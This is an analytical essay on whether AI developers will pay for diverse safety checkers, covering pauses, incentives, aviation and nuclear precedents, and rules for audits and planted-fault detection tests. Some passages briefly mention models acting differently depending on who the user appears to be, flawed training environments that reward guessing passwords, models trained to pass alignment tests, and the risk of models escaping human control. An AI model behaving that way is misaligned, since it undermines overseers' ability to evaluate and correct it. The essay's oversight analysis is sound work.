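The 14-day wait could matter more, because it recurs with every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies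 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about Anthropic's offer, comparing it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. Share prices can move for many reasons in one morning, but the rise gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss.

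Anthropic probably gave up more in an earlier decision. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but gave access only to a small group of cyber-defence partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks and released them generally. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was listing nine sacrifices for safety in reply to a critic, so the list is not a neutral sample of the company's choices. Still, Anthropic began holding back its best model in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause, which suggests that the wording of a commitment is a poor guide to what a company will do.

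### What the pauses imply for diverse checkers

These cases all concern time and staff. None shows a developer choosing a checker because it differs from the model it checks, so any conclusion from them about diverse checkers is indirect.

If computing power is what limits a developer's progress, a checker that adds 10% to the computing bill stretches a year's work by about five weeks, roughly the delay Anthropic accepted in November. On the same assumption, OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, which uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, would stretch that work by about ten weeks a year. A diverse checker that only reads and flags work could use much less computing than either, so a developer that refuses to buy one probably has other reasons besides the expense.

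Anthropic's summer pause offers the closest example in the record of a developer accepting a delay for slower checking. When the company resumed most of its reinforcement learning, it kept some high-risk environments out of use until people had reviewed them or it had updated its monitoring tools. This delay affected only a small and obviously dangerous part of training, and it came soon after an embarrassment.

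A pause is also easier for a company to accept than a second checker, because it ends after a few weeks and the company can announce it and get some credit. A second checker costs money every month, and the better it works, the fewer incidents there are to remind anyone why the company bought it. A developer's willingness to pause after a breach is therefore weak evidence that it will still be paying for the extra checker two years later.

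### Can one careful developer pull the others up?

Amodei's answer to the prisoner's dilemma is a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, it asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can copy published safety methods.

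In the game, this amounts to a penalty for skipping while the rival checks. Suppose the penalty is 3, so that skipping alone earns 7 instead of 10, as in the earlier example with customers. A developer that checks while its rival skips still loses 2, because it gets 3 instead of 5. But the rival now does better by checking too, since it gets 8 instead of 7. Once both check, the first developer also gets 8, so it has lost 2 in one round and gains 3 in every round after that. A company willing to go first can therefore get the whole industry to check without a law or agreement.

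Some history supports this. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also built on these frameworks. Developers may have commercial reasons to keep such checks, too. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, give a company more influence over future rules, and protect its public image if something goes wrong.

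But some rewards, such as a reputation for safety, can keep one developer checking indefinitely without changing what the others do. Suppose that a good reputation adds 3 to the payoff of a developer that checks alone, with no penalty for the one that skips. The careful developer now gets 6, more than the 5 it would get by skipping. Its rival still gets 10 by skipping and only 8 by checking, so it keeps skipping.

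Critics also object to what a company has to do to lead. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works best for a company at the front, and that being at the front speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He sees less reason to insist on leading because Amodei says the race to the top still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. He adds that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters.

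The political communication scholar David Karpf doubts the motive, arguing that Amodei's moral concerns and commercial interests can't be aligned. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei was very worried about the pace of AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead in November.

The objection about speed seems more serious, because good motives wouldn't answer it. But it is weaker for checkers than for safety practices in general, because a developer doesn't need the most capable model to show that a checker from another family catches faults in training environments. The developer does need to publish the results, because candidates, customers and rivals can't respond to a check they don't know about. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers, for example, gave competitors both the design and evidence that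 it had come to need little compute.

### Which checks pay for themselves?

A developer has a selfish reason to keep a check if

cost of the check < fall in the chance of failure × loss that the developer itself would bear.

Vetting training environments often meets this condition, because the developer suffers from its own bad environments. Flawed environments contributed to both Anthropic's April freeze and its pause after the summer incidents. Suppose a second opinion on the environments takes one day and has a 10% chance of preventing a three-week pause. It saves 2.1 days on average, which is more time than it takes, even if the rival skips it.

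Graders can benefit a developer even if no incident occurs. Training with a grader that accepts fewer wrong answers should produce a more capable model, so competition gives developers a reason to use a grader from another model family wherever that improves accuracy.

Monitoring agents is harder to justify by the delays it prevents alone. At an overhead of 20%, it would take ten extra weeks a year, so it would have to prevent about five pauses as long as OpenAI's each year to make up the time. The developer therefore also needs to count other losses that monitoring could prevent, such as legal claims, lost customers and closer government attention. If the overhead fell to 1%, as it has for Anthropic's classifiers, monitoring would take about half a week a year, and preventing one two-week pause every four years would make up for it. Reducing a check's overhead may therefore do more to keep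 it in use than persuading a company to be generous.

A developer is likely to underestimate what it loses by going without a diverse checker, because the checker's main benefit is catching faults that the usual checker misses and the developer doesn't know about. The developer could get a better estimate by running the diverse checker on a random 2% of its environments for a few months and counting the real faults that only that checker found. This would cost about a fiftieth as much as checking every environment, though it could still miss very rare faults.

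The condition fails most clearly for disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A check that removed this risk for $500 million a year would be worth paying for from the public's point of view but not from the company's, even if its rivals were paying for the same check.

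## Could rules make diverse checking affordable for everyone?

A rule that covered every developer would remove the main competitive reason to skip a check. It might also make checking cheaper, for instance by letting many developers share one set of test cases. But inspectors would need to verify that two checkers make different mistakes, which is hard. Aviation and nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades.

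### How aviation and nuclear regulators treat identical systems

An airliner carries several flight control computers so that the others can take over if one breaks. This protects against random breakdowns, such as a burnt-out chip, but if the computers and their software are identical, a design mistake can make them all fail at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

US and European rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore have to look for causes that could make several systems fail at once, but they can choose the remedy. Airbus gave the A320 two types of flight control computer with different hardware and software. Boeing put three different processors in each of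 the 777's main flight computers, but ran the same source code on all of them. It had planned to have separate teams write separate programs, but the teams needed so many clarifications of the requirements that Boeing decided they were no longer independent.

Manufacturers can also meet less strict requirements by using diverse systems. Under ARP4754, an industry guideline that regulators accept, a manufacturer normally develops a system to the strictest of five levels if its failure would be catastrophic. If two independent systems would both have to fail to cause the catastrophe, the manufacturer may develop both to the second-strictest level instead. An AI developer faces a similar choice between one excellent checker and two different ones that are slightly worse. However, DO-178C, the aviation software standard, cautions that the protection from using different programs usually can't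 be measured, and treats it as an addition to normal testing and review.

Nuclear regulators have been more prescriptive. In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey sent a shutdown signal, but two circuit breakers of the same design failed to open. Opening either one would have shut down the reactor. Operators shut it down by hand. The next year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to have certain backup equipment that differed from the normal shutdown system.

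For digital protection systems, the commission also asks applicants to assume that one software fault disables every identical channel. If the plant couldn't cope, the applicant has to add a different backup. Since 2023 the commission has been willing to accept other measures if the applicant can show the risk is low.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

An inspector can see that two computers have different parts or that different people wrote their software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether such differences make failures independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases.

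The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made unrelated mistakes that happened to matter on the same unusual inputs. (Language models' errors overlap in much the same way, even when the models come from different companies.)

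The programs' diversity still helped. On average, a program failed on about 700 of the million cases. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two programs in a randomly chosen trio would fail together on about 37 cases, so a majority vote would fail about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one case.

In 1997, the software researcher Les Hatton used these results to ask whether a customer should pay for several versions of a program or one better version. Hatton favoured several, because no known way of improving a single program promised a comparable gain. Three programs can cost up to three times as much to write as one, although they share a specification and tests. The comparison also depends on the versions being about equally good, since a customer who happened to pick one of the six programs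 that never failed would have gained nothing from two more.

The experiment suggests that inspectors enforcing AI rules should measure how often checkers fail together. Using different authors and code made joint failures much rarer, but a regulator who assumed the checkers failed independently would have expected only a tenth of the joint failures that occurred.

### What AI rules required in late 2026

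None of the main American and European rules requires a developer to use a checker that differs from the model it checks. They are mostly about whether someone outside the company looks at its safety work.

| Rule | Legal force | Outside check | Who or what must do the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | None required, but developers disclose any evaluator's role | No rule |
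| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Same as California | No rule |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Annual audit | A competent auditor without conflicts of interest |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Tests by outside evaluators, with exceptions | Qualified, independent evaluators |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor or evaluator | An "independent" one, with no definition |

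According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law instead requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the role of any third-party evaluators among the report's contents, so a developer that used none can state that.

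Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law also sets no minimum standard, so a company could write that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant.

New York's law changed in a similar way. Its first version required auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers dropped the requirement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended act has the same disclosure rule as California's.

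In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed requirements on auditor competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. But the auditor tests whether a company follows its own framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A company that promised to vet its training environments with its own model would pass if it did so.

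The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to regulating who tests a model. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one they have already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody qualified, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days. The code doesn't require the outsiders' AI tools to differ from the model they test.

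Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

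Companies also appear free to choose their evaluators and keep the findings private, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* notes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an evaluator or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the accord does leave this gap, so an auditor that helped design a company's controls could also approve them.

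Congress is considering stricter rules. Under a June draft, the government would certify "independent verification organizations" to audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that two of the draft's backers then introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large developers. The bill was still in committee in September.

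*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers.

Musk's proposal is closer to diverse checking. He wants the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. Testers with different methods, and probably different AI tools, would then check each model. But the tests would come too late to catch flaws in training environments before a model had learned from them.

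An auditor could satisfy every rule in the table while using Claude to audit Claude. The company and its auditor would be legally independent, but their checkers could still miss the same faults.

### Three ways to write a rule

A rule could require a specific kind of checker, such as a second opinion from a different model family on every training environment. It could instead let developers choose their checkers but require a measured detection rate. Or it could place outside evaluators inside companies to judge whether the checks are good enough.

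These options affect large and small developers differently. The table uses invented costs for a large developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI development and a small one that spends $20 million.

| Requirement | Cost to large developer | Cost to small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Different checker, adding 2% to spending | $100 million (2%) | $400,000 (2%) |
| Detection test costing $1 million a year | $1 million (0.02%) | $1 million (5%) |
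| Five resident evaluators at $400,000 each | $2 million (0.04%) | $2 million (10%) |

The test and the evaluators take a much bigger share of the small developer's budget because they cost almost the same however much the developer builds. The cost given for the test excludes the checkers a developer needs to pass it, and those might cost more than the test.

#### Naming the kind of checker

Inspectors could quite easily verify that a developer follows this rule by comparing the number of training environments with the checker's usage records, or with the bills if the developer rents the checker from another company.

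But the records would show only that the checker ran. A developer could pick the cheapest qualifying model, give it poor instructions and dismiss most of its flags. A different model is useful only if it isn't much less accurate than the developer's best one, so a developer could obey the rule and end up with worse checking than if it had used its own best model twice.

"Different" is also hard to define. Kim and colleagues found a pair of models from different companies that almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. A regulator could require different training data, but it would then need to inspect data that companies keep secret.

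#### Requiring a detection rate

A regulator or standards body could plant known faults among real training environments and count how many get past all of a developer's checks. It would also have to limit false alarms, or a developer could pass the test by flagging everything.

This rule would reward diversity without requiring it. Suppose checkers may miss at most 4% of planted faults. In the earlier example, two checkers from one family together missed 4.2%, and replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family cut this to 3.3%. The developer could meet the limit by making that replacement or by making the original two more accurate, and would presumably choose whichever cost less.

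Telling such checkers apart requires many planted faults. With 1,000 faults and a true miss rate of 4%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a test could easily fail to distinguish a miss rate of 3.3% from one of 4.2%. To show with 95% confidence that its checks miss no more than 1% of faults, a developer would have to catch 299 out of 299, because a system that missed exactly 1% would do this only 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). For a stricter limit of 0.1%, it would have to catch 2,995 in a row.

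Nobody can test aircraft software for long enough to show that it fails at most once in a billion hours, so aviation regulators examine how the manufacturer developed it. Regulators would probably have to judge AI checks meant to stop very rare disasters by how they were developed, too.

Developers could cheat by training their checkers on leaked faults, or by giving the checkers extra computing time on the day of the test. A tester could make this harder by keeping the faults secret, replacing them often and planting them without notice. A more basic weakness is that the tester can plant only faults somebody has thought of. For example, a tester might not have thought to include login screens without passwords until Anthropic discovered that problem.

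#### Placing evaluators inside companies

Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. They could find things that usage records and planted faults don't show, such as whether staff are wrongly dismissing correct flags. They could also confirm to rivals and the public that a company checks its training environments.

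The objections are mostly about independence. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that evaluators who have a desk at the company and join staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

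A company could also overwhelm evaluators with documents. Chiodo says that access to a million documents is as useless as access to none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. Amodei would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

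Staffing would be difficult too. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. A small developer might have to host nearly as many evaluators as it has engineers, and there may not be enough qualified people to audit even the large developers.

Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. An embedded evaluator who tests a model through an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

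A regulator could partly solve some of these problems by assigning evaluators, rotating them between companies and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to in proportion to their spending. This would stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators and greatly reduce the burden on small developers.

Judging the evaluators is harder. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants them to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning and notice if a company had hired an evaluator who was too friendly to it.

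### What happens after an outsider finds a fault

Even an excellent evaluator does little good if the company ignores the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for public responses to findings in 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Governments had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

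The companies may have done better than this suggests. They could have fixed problems quietly or without crediting the outsiders who found them, and some findings concerned older models that a company was about to replace. But customers and regulators couldn't have known whether a company had quietly fixed a problem or left it alone, and a company that never has to respond can more easily neglect a problem that would take months to solve.

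A rule could require developers to respond in writing to each serious finding within, say, 30 days, and require a second test to confirm any repair. Both steps would cost little compared with the evaluation itself. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, also wants rules that make companies fix deficiencies, so that evaluations don't become "a checkbox exercise".

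Penalties have to be large enough to change a developer's decision. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If skipping a check saves $10 million and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, the expected fine is at most $1.5 million. A developer that cared only about money would skip the check, unless it also feared lawsuits or losing customers. A regulator that could delay a model's release would have much more leverage.

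### Is it too early to set a standard?

Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may have taught models to do well on those tests. Their safety claims are also too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them, and to leave standards for later.

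In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate of independent verification organisations concedes that the field is "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". The advocate hopes that creating these organisations will help to develop that science.

Cotra's argument is persuasive about the risk of losing control of AI, but it is weaker for narrower checks. People can agree that a training environment is faulty if it rewards guessing a password. They can also plant such faults and count how many a checker finds. A regulator could start with a detection rate for training environments and use embedded evaluators to gather evidence on risks that nobody can measure yet.

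Rules could also lock in today's checkers. Early in 2025, a regulator impressed by Anthropic's first classifiers might have required a separate model to read every conversation. That rule would have prohibited Anthropic's later design, which screens conversations with a probe first and needs far less computing.

A rule that requires a minimum detection rate avoids most of this problem, because a developer can switch to any checker that meets it. If a regulator names a kind of checker instead, it could allow alternatives that a developer shows to be at least as good, as the nuclear commission now does in some cases. It could also make the rule expire after two years unless someone renews it, which seems sensible because a checker can be outdated within months.

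### Would rules favour incumbents or foreign developers?

Fixed costs are the clearest way rules could favour incumbents. Desai sells audits, but warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller companies would leave gaps in the market. Lawmakers have responded with thresholds, such as the $500 million threshold in the June draft. A threshold protects small developers, but it also exempts any small company that builds a dangerous model. A shared, publicly funded detection test would let a regulator include small companies at little cost.

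Rules that specify the kind of checker could help incumbents in another way. If small developers had to use a strong model from another family, many would have to buy access from a larger competitor, which could raise the price, withdraw access or learn about their work. Letting them use open models would reduce this dependence, but those models are less capable.

If a country's rules slow its developers, foreign competitors may catch up. The risk depends on the check. A check that adds 1% to the computing bill would hardly slow a developer down, and better vetting of training environments might even save time.

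According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports, for example. This answer is convincing for quick checks, but less so for many requirements that each take a few weeks, particularly if the lead is only several months.

A country can also apply its rules to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based. Foreign companies would then gain no advantage in that market, but could still skip the checks on models they used at home or sold elsewhere. Only an international agreement would address that, and Rubio-Licht expects that it will be hard to get Chinese developers to cooperate.

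### What companies may agree among themselves

Without legislation, companies could agree to use better checkers, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

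Courts usually treat technical standards more leniently, because standards can help customers and make products safer. Publishing test methods, sharing planted faults through a neutral body, and letting any developer apply for the same test would probably carry little legal risk. An agreement to delay releases or limit research spending would be much riskier, since it would directly reduce competition. Legal uncertainty alone can discourage cooperation. Cotra notes that sharing detailed safety information privately with competitors is very difficult, socially and legally, so companies mostly learn from what their rivals publish.

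Companies can also misuse a safety standard against their competitors. In the 1980 vote on an American electrical code, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, packed a meeting with new members to keep out a cheaper plastic product. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust liability. Large AI developers could try something similar by writing a standard for checkers that only their own models could meet.

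Companies that agree on a minimum standard can end up agreeing not to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean it better than the law required, but agreed not to compete by doing so. AI companies that set a common minimum detection rate would need to leave each company free to exceed it and to advertise that it had.

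Congress could reduce the legal risk by authorising a standards body and having a government agency oversee it, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the stockbrokers' regulator. The agency could approve each standard, hear complaints from small developers and impose the same requirements on companies that refuse to join.
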